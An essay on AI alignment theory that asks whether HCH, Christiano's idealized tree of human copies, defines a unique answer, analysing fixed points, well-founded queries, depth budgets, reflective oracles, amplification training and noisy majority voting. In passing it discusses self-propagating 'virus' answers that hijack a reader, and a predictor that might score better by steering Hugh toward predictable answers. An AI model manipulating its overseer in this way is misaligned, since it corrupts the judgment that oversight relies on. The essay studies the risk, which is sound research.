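# Does HCH define a unique answer? Randomness, question wording and decomposition in idealized deliberation trees

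## What is HCH, and what would it take for it to give one answer?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about what a person would conclude if he could think a question through with the help of copies of himself. He receives a question, may ask the copies further questions, and then answers. Each copy can do the same, which is why the name contains itself. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, use HCH as a model of a person's best judgment. Some have also considered using it, or a similar process, to define what a person values. Both uses seem to assume that the process returns one answer.

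Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) defines HCH through a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer Q if Hugh had the machine. Consulting the machine therefore amounts to consulting a copy of Hugh, who also has the machine and can consult another copy, and so on.

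HCH can be pictured as a tree in which each copy is a node that receives one question and returns one answer. The top node receives the root question, and its answer is the answer of the whole tree. A node's decomposition is how it splits its question into subquestions and combines their answers.

In the comments under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway pointed out that if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine that same question, his copy will do the same, and so will the next copy. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy builds an infinite tower in which nobody does any work, but pointed out that other strategies succeed. Hugh can answer whatever he is able to answer directly, and split up only what is too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it if he had three lemmas, and ask for each one separately. The copy who gets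 the first lemma might need smaller lemmas in turn. Eventually a copy can prove his lemma directly, and the copies pass the results back up. The definition of HCH doesn't require Hugh to work this way, so he has to choose to.

If a tree has ten levels and each person works for one day and asks ten queries, it contains about 1.1 billion people and three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass one another pointers to information. He added that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic.

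Nobody can run the unlimited version, because it would take infinitely many copies of one human and, as the commenter Rafael Harth observed, time would have to stop for each copy while the copies below him worked. So Christiano sketched versions that somebody could build, in which a prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner or a betting market replaces the perfect imitation. These versions only approximate the ideal. If the ideal has two answers, an approximation will still give one of them, and nobody could tell from the definition alone whether it was the right one.

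### A clinic or a wetland

Suppose a public fund can pay to build a clinic or to save a wetland that will otherwise disappear, but not both. The fund asks Hugh which to choose. Hugh favours the clinic only if (A) people would make good use of it and (B) its benefit outweighs the loss of the wetland.

The simplest tree for this has two levels. Hugh is at the top with the root question, "Should the fund build the clinic or save the wetland?" He writes two subquestions, A and B, and sends each to a different copy of himself on the level below. Neither copy sees the other's question. Each thinks for his allotted time and returns yes or no. Hugh returns "clinic" if both answers are yes and "wetland" if either is no.

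Question A is mostly factual and concerns where patients live and how far they will travel, while question B depends on Hugh's values. The tree cannot supply facts that Hugh lacks and has no means of collecting, so the copy at A may have to guess, or Hugh may reasonably answer that the fund should commission a survey first. Christiano accepted this limit from the start, using the mass of Mars as his example. A badly informed tree can still return one definite answer, so ignorance is a separate problem from having no single answer.

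### The consultation map

Before he had the name HCH, Christiano described the same idea more formally as "considered judgment" in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay preserved on Arbital. In this account, questions and answers are files on one particular computer, each at most a gigabyte. A function J reads a question file and immediately writes an answer file. The person does not see how J works.

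The person finds a question Q on the computer and has a few days to answer it. He may write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend, and he may call J on any question, as often as he likes. At the end he writes an answer file. What he writes depends on Q, J, himself and his surroundings. Christiano holds the person and his surroundings fixed, so the same period repeats each time with only Q and J changed.

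This defines the consultation map R, which turns a machine J into a machine R[J] that answers every question the way the person would after those days with J at his side. Christiano thinks of R[J] as an improved J, since the person can use everything J offers and add his own work. For example, suppose the person is asked whether white can force a win from some chess position. He can list white's legal moves and ask J whether white wins from each resulting position. If J is right about all of those, the person will be right about the original position, even if J was wrong about it.

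The interesting machines are those that R leaves unchanged:

J = R[J]

Such a J is a solution, or fixed point, of the map. When the person consults it, they give exactly the answers it already gives. Christiano says that such a J reflects the person's considered judgment, and he borrows the philosophers' term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which further reflection doesn't change a person's views. Hugh's machine in the later post must meet the same condition, since it must answer as Hugh would if he could consult that machine.

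In the clinic case, if a machine J answers yes to both A and B, Hugh will return "clinic" when he consults it as described above, so R[J] answers "clinic" to the root question. J is a solution only if it also answers "clinic" there, so a machine that answered yes, yes and "wetland" would fail. Hugh must also answer yes to A, and yes to B, when he can consult J on those questions. A solution is thus a whole set of answers in which each one is what Hugh would say given the others.

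Christiano was right when he wrote in the 2016 post that HCH is easy to specify very precisely, but a precise specification may have more than one solution. For example, both 0 and 1 satisfy the equation x = x².

### From good answers to a definition of values

Christiano first wanted to show how someone with an extremely good prediction algorithm could build a machine that does what they want. If the right answer to any question could be computed, the machine could answer "What should the machine do?" and act on the answer. Christiano proposed considered judgment as a substitute for the right answer. The essay on Arbital sketches how a predictor might reach it. The person keeps a log of questions and answers, and J's answer to Q is the predicted entry after Q. In 99 cases out of 100, the machine uses that prediction. In the remaining case, it also calls on the person, who spends the allotted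 days on a sample question, with J to consult, and adds the result to the log. If the predictions were perfect, J would equal R[J].

Christiano called HCH "our best way to precisely specify 'a human's enlightened judgment'" in the post that introduced the name. He added that it has "plenty of problems" but that for now he knew of nothing better, and there were few alternatives to compare it with. His hopes for the versions that could be built depended on the human being suitably prudent and wise. Even then he saw a tradeoff, because a more guarded human makes the system more likely to reflect the human's interests but limits what it can do.

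One can also use such a process to define what a person values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general strategy indirect normativity. One describes a process and lets its outcome be the goal, instead of writing the goal down directly. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) had already tried to make one such goal precise. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without caveats.

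Another of Christiano's essays, *Indirect decision theory* on Arbital, contains the simplest version of this step. Let U be a function that assigns a number to every possible world, with higher numbers for better worlds. Christiano doubts that his own U has any simple description, so he defines U(w) as how good he would judge the world w to be after "an idealized process of reflection". Similarly, he defines U′(a) as how good he would judge the action a to be after such reflection. The machine should take the action with the highest expected U′.

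Once we define the process of reflection as HCH, the tree's answer of "clinic" makes it true that Hugh, on reflection, prefers the clinic. Until now that answer was advice, and it could have been wrong, because Hugh might have wanted the wetland all along.

This is why uniqueness matters more for the second use. Somebody who wants advice can accept a process that might return either of two sensible recommendations. Christiano said he would happily settle for a very good answer from his question-answering machine, since a very good machine could help to design a better one. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center on getting AI systems to report honestly what they know, takes a similar approach to factual questions. It advises researchers mostly to set aside borderline cases, such as whether an object that an AI has assembled from scratch really counts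 as a strawberry, and to look for cases where a method is unambiguously wrong.

A definition of values has less room for this. If the same tree can return either "clinic" or "wetland", no fact about Hugh outside the tree would show that one of them is wrong. Similarly, if reflection on a world can end in two different numbers, U does not assign a number to that world. Christiano has a partial reply, because he expects a machine that is uncertain about the outcome of reflection to behave sensibly given that uncertainty. This is a good answer when reflection has one outcome and the machine does not know it. It helps less when two different machines both satisfy J = R[J], because the equation doesn't determine how likely each one is, and the machine would have to get those probabilities from somewhere else. Christiano thought that a process of reflection trusted with the entire future must meet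 a much higher standard than one that works out the consequences of actions today.

The same difficulty arises in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which defines a utility function through a chain of delegates instead of a tree. A person picks whoever they most trust to decide for them, by default a version of themselves from the near future. That delegate picks the next, and after many such choices the last delegate evaluates the actions available now. In a deterministic world this gives a single chain. The authors note that in the real world each person picks a probability distribution over delegates, so someone must decide how to aggregate those delegates' judgments. They believe the questions this raises can be resolved but acknowledge that they are not straightforward, and they present the proposal as an illustration, not a finished definition.

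One might object that people's values are not so definite. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss much of the rich content of human values, and that a utility function cannot represent values that may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. A clinic and a wetland may be such a pair. If so, a process that always returned a single number might misdescribe Hugh's values, and it is an open question whether a definition of values needs to give a unique answer at all.

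### Four ways to lose the single answer

Even with Hugh and his surroundings fixed, several different machines may satisfy the recursion J = R[J]. When a commenter raised this, Christiano conceded that specifying the human leaves a whole class of solutions unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of consultations ends. Suppose the copy at B cannot decide, so he asks the machine the root question again and plans to accept its answer. If the answer to A is yes, "clinic" and "wetland" can then each be a consistent answer to the root question, because the copy at B returns whichever one the machine gives.

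Or the human may answer partly at random. Given the same file and the same machine ten times, the copy at B may say yes six times and no four times, because the considerations are close and his answer depends on which one happens to occur to him first. The map R then yields probabilities of answers. Even if the tree's recursion has exactly one solution, meaning one set of probabilities, the tree would return "clinic" on some runs and "wetland" on others.

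The verdict may also change with the wording of the question or with its decomposition. J is a function from files to files, and "Should the fund build the clinic or save the wetland?" is a different file from "Should the fund save the wetland or build the clinic?" A machine can satisfy J = R[J] and still answer the two differently, as long as Hugh would too. Hugh could also decompose the question in more than one reasonable way. Instead of asking A and B, he could have one copy make the best case for the clinic and another make the best case for the wetland, and then compare the two cases. His choice depends on what he is inclined to do on that occasion, and a small change in the file might change it.

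All of these can happen with one human and one set of rules. The verdict may also change with the human's starting state or the rules of the tree. Harth made this point in the comments by writing HCH with two subscripts, h for the human and t for the time each copy has to think, and describing it as a family of schemes. One could add subscripts for the number of levels and the number of queries. The human's state includes what he believes about his own situation, and Christiano came across an odd example while working out how to train his predictor. If a person flips 100,000 coins to generate a practice question, and the result is a meaningful question about the methodology of science, he may well conclude that something fishy is going on, and it is hard to predict what he will do next. Hugh might likewise treat the clinic question differently if he thought it was an exercise. Any particular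 tree can still be determinate despite this variation. Hugh with an hour per question may return "clinic" every time, under every wording, while Hugh with a week may just as reliably return "wetland". Someone would then have to decide which tree represents Hugh's judgment.

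## Does the recursion have exactly one solution?

In his essay on considered judgment, Christiano cited Brouwer's fixed point theorem to claim that at least one machine J always satisfies J = R[J], as long as J may answer at random. The claim holds under some mild conditions, but the theorem does not limit how many such machines there are.

### Why at least one solution exists

A function is continuous if a small enough change to the input makes only a small change to the output. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function that sends every point of a region back into that region leaves at least one point where it was, provided the region is closed and bounded, has finitely many dimensions and contains the straight line between any two of its points. In one dimension, the graph of such a function f can be drawn from the left edge to the right edge of a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. The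 graph can't be below the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) at the left edge or above it at the right edge, so it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p.

To apply this to HCH, we can describe a machine J by a list of probabilities, one for each question-answer pair. Christiano's files hold at most a gigabyte, so the list is finite, though very long. Any weighted average of two such lists is also such a list, so the lists form a region of the right kind, and R maps each list in that region to a list in the same region.

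We still need to show that R is continuous. Suppose Hugh can make at most k calls to J, and J draws a fresh answer for each call. The probability that Hugh gives a particular answer is then a sum over all the ways the calls could turn out. Each term multiplies at most k of J's probabilities by probabilities that depend only on Hugh, so the sum is a polynomial in J's probabilities and is therefore continuous.

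Whether a solution exists can depend on whether Hugh's calls are limited. Suppose Hugh keeps putting his own question to J, answers no as soon as he hears a yes, and answers yes only if he never hears one. (This ignores the fact that he could take forever.) If J has any chance of answering yes, Hugh is certain to hear a yes eventually, so he answers no. If J has no chance of answering yes, Hugh answers yes. In both cases Hugh and J have different chances of answering yes, so there is no solution. If Hugh can make only ten calls, he answers yes with probability (1 − p)^10, where p is the chance that J answers yes. The two probabilities are equal at about p = 0.165, which gives a solution.

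J must also be free to answer at random, because if Hugh always gives the opposite of J's answer, no machine with a fixed answer can agree with him. The argument does not show that the solution is unique, since a graph can meet the diagonal at many points or lie along it.

### Four toy cases

Suppose Hugh consults J on a yes/no question before answering that same question himself. A sensible Hugh would not do this on purpose, but he might do it through intermediate questions, as the copy at B did when he sent the choice between clinic and wetland back to the machine. Let p be the chance that J answers yes, and f(p) the chance that Hugh then answers yes. The solutions are the values of p where f(p) = p.

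If Hugh copies J, then f(p) = p, so every value of p is a solution and the recursion does not constrain the answer.

If he contradicts J, then f(p) = 1 − p, and the only solution is p = 1/2. The probabilities are therefore unique, but both verdicts are equally likely.

Now suppose Hugh adopts J's answer with probability 0.4 and otherwise makes up his own mind, with yes and no equally likely. Then f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, and the only solution to f(p) = p is again p = 1/2.

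Finally, suppose he consults J three times and goes with the majority. He answers yes if he hears three yeses, which has probability p³, or exactly two, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). His total probability of answering yes is therefore f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Setting this equal to p gives three solutions: 0, 1/2 and 1. The solution reached by applying f repeatedly depends on the starting value. From 0.6 the values rise to 0.648, then 0.716, and on towards 1. From 0.4 they fall towards 0. They stay at 1/2 only if they start there.

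The solution at 1/2 is odd in another way too. Johnson, Podder and Skerman (2018), in *Random tree recursions*, studied a close relative of the majority rule. They looked at random trees in which each node has λ children on average, and at properties that a tree has exactly when at least two of the root's children start trees with the same property. The chance p that a tree has such a property must satisfy

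p = 1 − e^(−λp)(1 + λp)

Above a critical λ of about 3.35, this equation has three solutions. The largest is the probability that the tree contains an infinite subtree, starting at the root, in which every node has two children. The smallest is 0, the probability of a property that no tree has. Joel Spencer had asked which property satisfying the recursion has the middle solution as its probability, and Johnson and colleagues proved that none does. They call such solutions rogue.

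The test for rogue solutions also works for Hugh's majority rule. A copy is pivotal if changing his answer would change the verdict. A solution is rogue exactly when the chain of pivotal copies can continue down the tree forever. At p = 1/2, a copy's answer changes the majority only when the other two copies disagree, which happens half the time. Each pivotal copy therefore has an average of 1.5 pivotal copies directly below him, so the chain can continue forever and the solution is rogue. The verdict can depend on copies arbitrarily far down, and nothing in the tree determines whether it is yes or no. At p = 0 and p = 1, the other two copies always agree, so no copy is pivotal and neither solution is rogue.

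### Weird answers that sustain themselves

In the comments under the HCH post, Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it, asked what the landscape of solutions looks like. He thought there were probably many, some of which might be weird. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same thing. Or the copies in HCH might irrationally believe that God exists but that nobody can communicate a proof. This belief could sustain itself, because a copy who heard it from the copies below would not expect to see a proof. Slepnev also asked whether an approximation of HCH would lead to the right solution.

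Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, conceded the point for queries that are not well-founded. He wrote that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

Christiano had already described something like the universal answer in his essay on considered judgment. Suppose J answers every question with the same text V, and V is a virus, meaning that reading it leads Hugh to answer V to any question. Then J = R[J]. Christiano thought this extreme case unlikely because Hugh can answer some questions without J, and he probably wouldn't answer those with a complicated virus. It is also unclear whether any text has this power over a person. But a harmful answer could spread through a network of related questions without copying itself perfectly, and Christiano thought this more plausible if Hugh runs brute force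 searches or consults J in circles.

Requiring a circular definition to be consistent can have the same effect as a search. Suppose somebody asks Hugh for a factor of 91 between 2 and 90. Hugh puts the same question to J and checks the number he gets back. If it divides 91, he returns it. If not, he returns the next number up, or 2 if he has reached 90. A machine can satisfy J = R[J] only if it returns 7 or 13, or chooses between them at random, because any other number would lead Hugh to return a different one. The requirement singles out these factors without anyone going through the candidates, and with a large enough number, it would single out factors that Hugh could never find himself.

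However, a solution only requires that Hugh repeat what he reads, so a text that persuades him to skip the check and pass it on also qualifies. Christiano hoped that Hugh could scrutinize his own reasoning closely enough to catch such answers and, if that turned out to be impossible, wanted to concentrate on well-founded queries, which don't allow this kind of hidden search.

### Making every chain of questions end

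The recursion has exactly one solution if the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of consultations ends. The proof works up from the bottom of the tree. The leaves are the copies of Hugh who answer without calling J. Their probabilities of giving each answer don't depend on J, so all solutions agree on their questions. The next step covers the questions for which Hugh calls J only on leaf questions. All solutions answer those calls with the same probabilities, so they agree on these questions too. Because every chain ends, repeating this step eventually shows that all solutions agree on every question.

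Johnson and colleagues note that the same holds for rules that colour each node of a tree according to its children's colours. A finite tree has only one consistent colouring, while an infinite tree typically has many. In *A survey of max-type recursive distributional equations*, Aldous and Bandyopadhyay (2005) attribute this non-uniqueness to the "boundary behavior" of an infinite tree, which roughly means what happens infinitely far from the root.

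Hugh can keep his queries well-founded by choosing them carefully. Kennaway proposed that Hugh ask only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense. Vaniver suggested that each copy pass down a record of the chain so far, so that somebody would notice if A depended on B, B on C, and C on A again. Even Christiano's chess example needs this sort of care. Positions can recur in chess, so a chain of queries might return to the position it started from, and then any verdict on that position might be consistent. This circularity is avoided if each question also includes the number of moves remaining.

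A depth budget has the same effect without relying on Hugh's good sense. Every question carries a number n. A copy that receives a question with n above zero can ask subquestions that carry n − 1, and a copy that receives a question with n at zero must answer alone. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* instead limits the total number of calls to the human. A copy that asks a subquestion decides how much of its own budget the subquestion may use, and gets back what is left over. Each subquestion gets less than the asking copy's whole budget, so these chains end too. In Ought's account, HCH is the limiting case in which the number of calls is unbounded.

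Stopping the tree at random, by giving each copy some chance of having to answer alone, works only if that chance is large enough. Under the majority rule, if each copy has a one in ten chance of answering alone and is then equally likely to say yes or no, there are still three solutions, at about 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94. Each copy consults 2.7 others on average, so the tree may never end. It is certain to end only if that average is at most one, which requires a stopping chance of at least two in three.

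### What a depth budget costs

Rafael Harth similarly defined a buildable HCH one level at a time. At level 0, a prediction algorithm learns to imitate the human alone. Each further level builds on the one before, and HCH is the limit as the number of levels goes to infinity. Harth pointed out that nobody can carry out infinitely many rounds of training. But the limit may also not exist, or it may depend on what happens at level 0.

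The toy cases show both problems. Suppose a copy who has to answer alone says yes with probability 0.6. The table gives the probability that the root says yes when it is one, two, three or ten levels above the leaves.

| What Hugh does | f(p) | Solutions | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies J | p | every p | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Contradicts J | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
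| Relies on J partly | 0.3 + 0.4p | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.500 |
| Takes the majority of three | 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 1.000 |

When Hugh copies, the tree returns the leaves' answer, and the levels above them have no effect on it. When he contradicts, the result alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 as depth increases. Both values come from well-defined trees, but neither is a solution of the unlimited recursion, and making the tree deeper never brings the result closer to 1/2.

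With partial reliance, the leaves' effect on the root's answer shrinks quickly as the tree gets deeper. The majority rule instead magnifies small differences in the leaves' probability of answering yes. If that probability is 0.51, the root answers yes with probability 0.92 after ten levels. Lowering the leaves' probability to 0.49 reduces the root's to 0.08.

A depth budget gives the recursion one solution, but someone has to choose the depth and decide what the copies at the bottom do. If Hugh copies or contradicts the answer he gets back, or takes the majority of several answers, those choices can determine the verdict.

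If neither Hugh nor J ever answers at random, J is a lookup table with one answer for each question. There are finitely many such tables, so repeatedly applying R must eventually produce a table that has come up before, and from then on the sequence cycles. A cycle of length one is a solution, and the alternation in Contradiction is a cycle of length two. With gigabyte files, there are so many tables that the first repeat might take unimaginably long.

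### When depth stops mattering

Partial reliance works well because each level shrinks the differences from the level below. If two sets of leaves differ by 0.5 in their chance of saying yes, the copies above them differ by 0.2, and the copies above those by 0.08.

The general condition is contraction. Choose a suitable way to measure the distance between two machines, and suppose that for some fixed number c below 1,

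distance(R[J], R[J′]) ≤ c × distance(J, J′)

for every pair of machines J and J′. Then R has exactly one solution, and repeated application of R leads to it from every starting point. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay derive this from a theorem of Banach's. They also show that, in trees like these, each extra level amounts to one more application of the map, so after n levels the effect of the leaves has shrunk by a factor of at least cⁿ.

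In the toy cases, c is the steepest slope of f, ignoring sign. Partial reliance meets the condition, with c = 0.4. Copying and contradicting have slopes of 1 and −1, so they narrowly fail the condition. The majority rule fails by more, because its slope reaches 1.5 in the middle.

One can estimate c for a more realistic Hugh by working out how much a different reply to each call could shift the probabilities of his final answer, then adding up these amounts over all the calls he makes for one question. If the total is at most some c below 1 for every question and every machine, R is a contraction. In the majority case, each of the three calls is decisive at most half the time, so the total is again bounded by 1.5.

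This condition is demanding, because HCH is attractive precisely because Hugh can rely on his copies. If he proves a conjecture from three lemmas, a different reply about any one of them could reverse his conclusion, so their total influence on his answer may be close to three. Requiring contraction in a single step would rule out this kind of work, but requiring well-founded queries would allow it.

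But R only needs to become a contraction after some fixed number of applications. With a depth budget of n, the result of applying R n + 1 times doesn't depend on the starting machine. The solution can also be unique when Hugh sometimes reasons in circles, provided he gives little enough weight to the answers he gets back that way.

### What reflective oracles guarantee

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, allow circular questions by using an oracle, a device that a program can call. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may itself call the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. They proved that such an oracle exists for all such programs at once, with no need for a finite list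 of questions. Their proof replaces Brouwer's theorem with an extension of Kakutani's, which can handle the sudden jump from no to yes.

Like the contradicting Hugh, a program can ask an oracle whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. The contradiction disappears if the oracle answers yes half the time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must answer this program that way.

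When a program copies the oracle's reply, the oracle can consistently answer yes always, never or exactly half the time. Any other probability would break the oracle's rule. If the program returned 1 with probability 0.7, for example, the oracle would have to answer yes every time.

So here too, a solution exists but need not be unique. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that agents who choose their actions with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only his own strategy. They also showed that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. For example, two drivers who only want to choose the same side of the road have three equilibria, in which both choose left, both choose right, or each flips a coin. Each of these equilibria has at least one reflective oracle that produces it.

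Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know, although for HCH somebody would still have to select the oracle. They also report that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to it, but nobody can generally tell how close the latest one is. If Hugh were a program, picking one such oracle and using it to define HCH would make HCH unique. But if the recursion has several solutions, the choice between them would depend on how somebody had constructed the oracle, not on anything about Hugh.

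### Which solution would a trained imitator reach?

Slepnev's question about approximations has a partial answer, because training has to start from some initial model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M. "Imitative amplification" repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Amp is the same as the consultation map R, so each round would add one level to the tree if training were perfect.

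*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how, at the start of such training, the model behaves randomly. It can't help the human yet, so in effect it learns from the human alone. As the model improves, the human's job becomes coordinating several copies of it. The imitator therefore follows the rows of the table from left to right. Under the majority rule, it ends at 1 if the unaided Hugh leans towards yes and at 0 if he leans towards no.

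This is somewhat reassuring about the virus. A machine that always answers V may be a solution to the recursion, but training that starts from the unaided human will not reach it unless a human, or an error in the imitation, produces V or something close to it. How far that message would then spread depends on what kinds of messages people tend to pass on.

The result can be sensitive to the starting point, though. Suppose Hugh does not realise that the early model is useless and takes the majority of three random replies. Training then begins at exactly 1/2, which is a solution, and even a tiny error in the imitation determines whether the model drifts to 0 or to 1.

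The essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* imagines a predictor that simulates a version of itself, which simulates another, and so on down to one that has crashed. According to the essay, each layer brings the prediction closer to a fixed point. This is true if people rely only partly on the predictions, but not if they copy or contradict them.

Training in small steps can help with contradiction. If each update moves the model only a tenth of the way to its target, the contradicting case goes from 0.9 to 0.82, then to 0.756, and gradually down to 1/2 without alternating. Small steps don't help with the majority rule, because the model still moves away from 1/2 and ends at 0 or 1.

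The field of performative prediction studies this kind of loop more generally. It deals with models whose predictions change the data on which people next train them. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. The central theorem has three conditions. The loss function, which measures the model's errors, must be curved enough (γ-strongly convex) and smooth enough (β-jointly smooth). And ε, the sensitivity of the data to changes in the model, must satisfy

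ε < γ/β

Repeated retraining then converges to a unique stable model. *Performative Prediction* (2023) also proves this using Banach's theorem. For Hugh's single question with squared error, γ/β equals 1 and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the convergence condition is again the contraction condition.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) includes an example with no stable model. Even when the conditions hold, retraining converges only in the infinite limit, so in practice people stop once the updates become small. Under the majority rule, a full round of retraining moves the model only from 0.51 to 0.515, and someone who stopped there might wrongly think it had settled near 1/2.

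In Christiano's own design, the machine learns from a log of questions and answers, so the outcome depends partly on chance. As a crude model, suppose the log starts with one yes and one no, and the machine answers yes with a probability equal to the share of yeses in the log so far. If Hugh copies the machine, every yes he adds makes the next one more likely. This process is called Pólya's urn. The share of yeses eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the majority rule it settles at 0 or 1, and the first few entries strongly influence which. Two runs with the same Hugh and the same rules could therefore end with opposite answers that both satisfy the recursion.

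A predictor might also score better by steering Hugh. When he copies it, every p is consistent, but his answers are easiest to predict at 0 and 1. A training method that rewarded the predictor for making Hugh predictable would favour those two solutions, whatever he would otherwise have thought. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call a prediction a fixed point if it matches the predictor's beliefs about the world after it has made the prediction. A prediction can be accurate in this sense even if it caused the outcome, so an imitator's accuracy alone would not show that it had found the solution Hugh would want.

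## What happens when each human in the tree answers partly at random?

With a depth budget, the recursion has exactly one solution, but that solution may be a verdict distribution, which gives the probability of each possible verdict. If Hugh answers partly at random and each copy's randomness is independent of the others', we can compute this distribution by starting from the leaves and applying the consultation map once per level. This works even if Hugh also chooses his subquestions at random.

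In the clinic tree, suppose the copy at A says yes nine times in ten and the copy at B says yes six times in ten. Hugh returns "clinic" only if both say yes, so the probability of "clinic" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This probability is well defined, but it is very weak evidence about whether Hugh prefers the clinic. A larger tree may give a clearer or less clear answer, depending on how the copies combine their replies.

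### When every answer has to be right

Suppose Hugh answers yes only when he hears yes to all 100 subquestions, yes is the correct answer to each, and each copy is independently right 99% of the time. The chance that all 100 subanswers are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the tree returns no about 63% of the time. The most likely verdict is then wrong, even though every copy is almost always right. To get all 100 right 95% of the time, each copy would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

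Larger trees need much more reliable copies. If each of the 1.1 billion copies in Christiano's ten-level tree made a mistake only once in a billion answers, the chance that none of them made one would be only about 33%. Many mistakes would do no harm, since a copy who gets a false lemma may notice that it contradicts something he knows.

Hugh can do much better by asking three copies each of the 100 questions and taking the majority answer. If each copy errs with probability 0.01, two or more of the three err with probability about 0.0003, and all 100 majorities are right about 97% of the time. This assumes that Hugh counts the votes correctly and that the copies err independently. Voting won't correct a mistake that all three copies make for the same reason.

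### A tree of noisy majorities

Hugh may also make mistakes when he counts the votes. Suppose every copy above the leaves puts his own question to three copies, takes the majority of their replies, and then gives the opposite answer with probability e. Let p be the chance that a reply from the level below is right, and let the margin m be the chance that it is right minus the chance that it is wrong, so that m = 2p − 1. The majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which corresponds to a margin of (3m − m³)/2. A flip with probability e multiplies any margin by 1 − 2e. One level up, the margin is therefore

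(1 − 2e)(3m − m³)/2

The margin stops changing when this expression equals m, which happens at m = 0, where the answer is a coin flip, and at m² = 3 − 2/(1 − 2e), if the right-hand side is positive. If the leaves are right more often than not, the error in a deep tree settles at the following values.

| Chance e that a copy flips the majority | Chance that a deep tree is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
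| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 50% |

At e = 0.05, voting keeps the error rate close to that of a single copy, however deep the tree is. If each copy instead heard only one reply and passed it on, flipping it 5% of the time, the chance of a wrong verdict after ten levels would be about 33%, even if every leaf answered correctly.

Above e = 1/6, the equation for m² has no positive solution, so whatever the starting margin, each added level shrinks it towards zero and makes the verdict more random. With e = 0.2 and perfect leaves, the root is right about 58% of the time after ten levels and 53% after twenty.

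The same equation appears in a model of public opinion. In *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*, Galam models people who meet in small groups and adopt the local majority's opinion, except for contrarians, who choose the opposite. In groups of three, a clear majority survives only if fewer than one person in six is a contrarian. If more than five in six are contrarians, the majority switches sides at every step, according to *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), much as the answer did when Hugh always contradicted the machine. *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* extends the equation to larger groups. The threshold for keeping a clear majority rises to about 23% for groups of five and about 30% for groups of nine.

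Engineers studied this problem much earlier because they wanted to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. Their "formulas" are circuits in which each component sends its output to only one other, just as each copy in the tree answers only the copy who asked. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, credits John von Neumann with discovering in 1956 that noisy three-way majorities can compute reliably, and Hajek and Weller with first establishing the exact threshold for components with three inputs. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) reports that majority voting is optimal for noisy formulas, so no other way of combining three yes/no replies would let Hugh's tree compute reliably above the threshold.

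A noisy tree also has to be deeper. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) presents a theorem by Evans and Schulman that a component which flips its output with probability e passes on at most (1 − 2e)² of the information about any one input. If each copy receives three replies and e = 0.05, a tree whose verdict depends on a very large number of facts needs at least 24% more levels than a tree without noise.

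These thresholds apply to copies who exchange single yes/no answers. Hugh's copies can explain their reasoning in up to a gigabyte of text, so he may spot a mistake even if two of the three copies made it. How much this helps depends on the question and on how well Hugh checks.

### Why near-ties are fragile

The majority rule magnifies small differences between the leaves. When m is small, the m³ term in the formula for the margin is negligible, so without noise each level multiplies the margin by about 1.5, and ten levels multiply it by about 58. After twenty levels, the root almost always says yes if the leaves say yes 50.1% of the time, and almost always says no if they say yes 49.9% of the time.

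The verdict distribution can therefore be concentrated on one answer even if Hugh barely leans towards it. A difference of 0.2 percentage points might come from how well he slept the night before.

However, a small difference in how often the leaves say yes shrinks at each level if they say yes more than about 79% of the time. If the leaves say yes 90% of the time, the next level does so 97.2% of the time. If they say yes 91% of the time, the next level does so 97.7% of the time. The one-point gap has roughly halved, and one more level reduces it to less than a tenth of a point.

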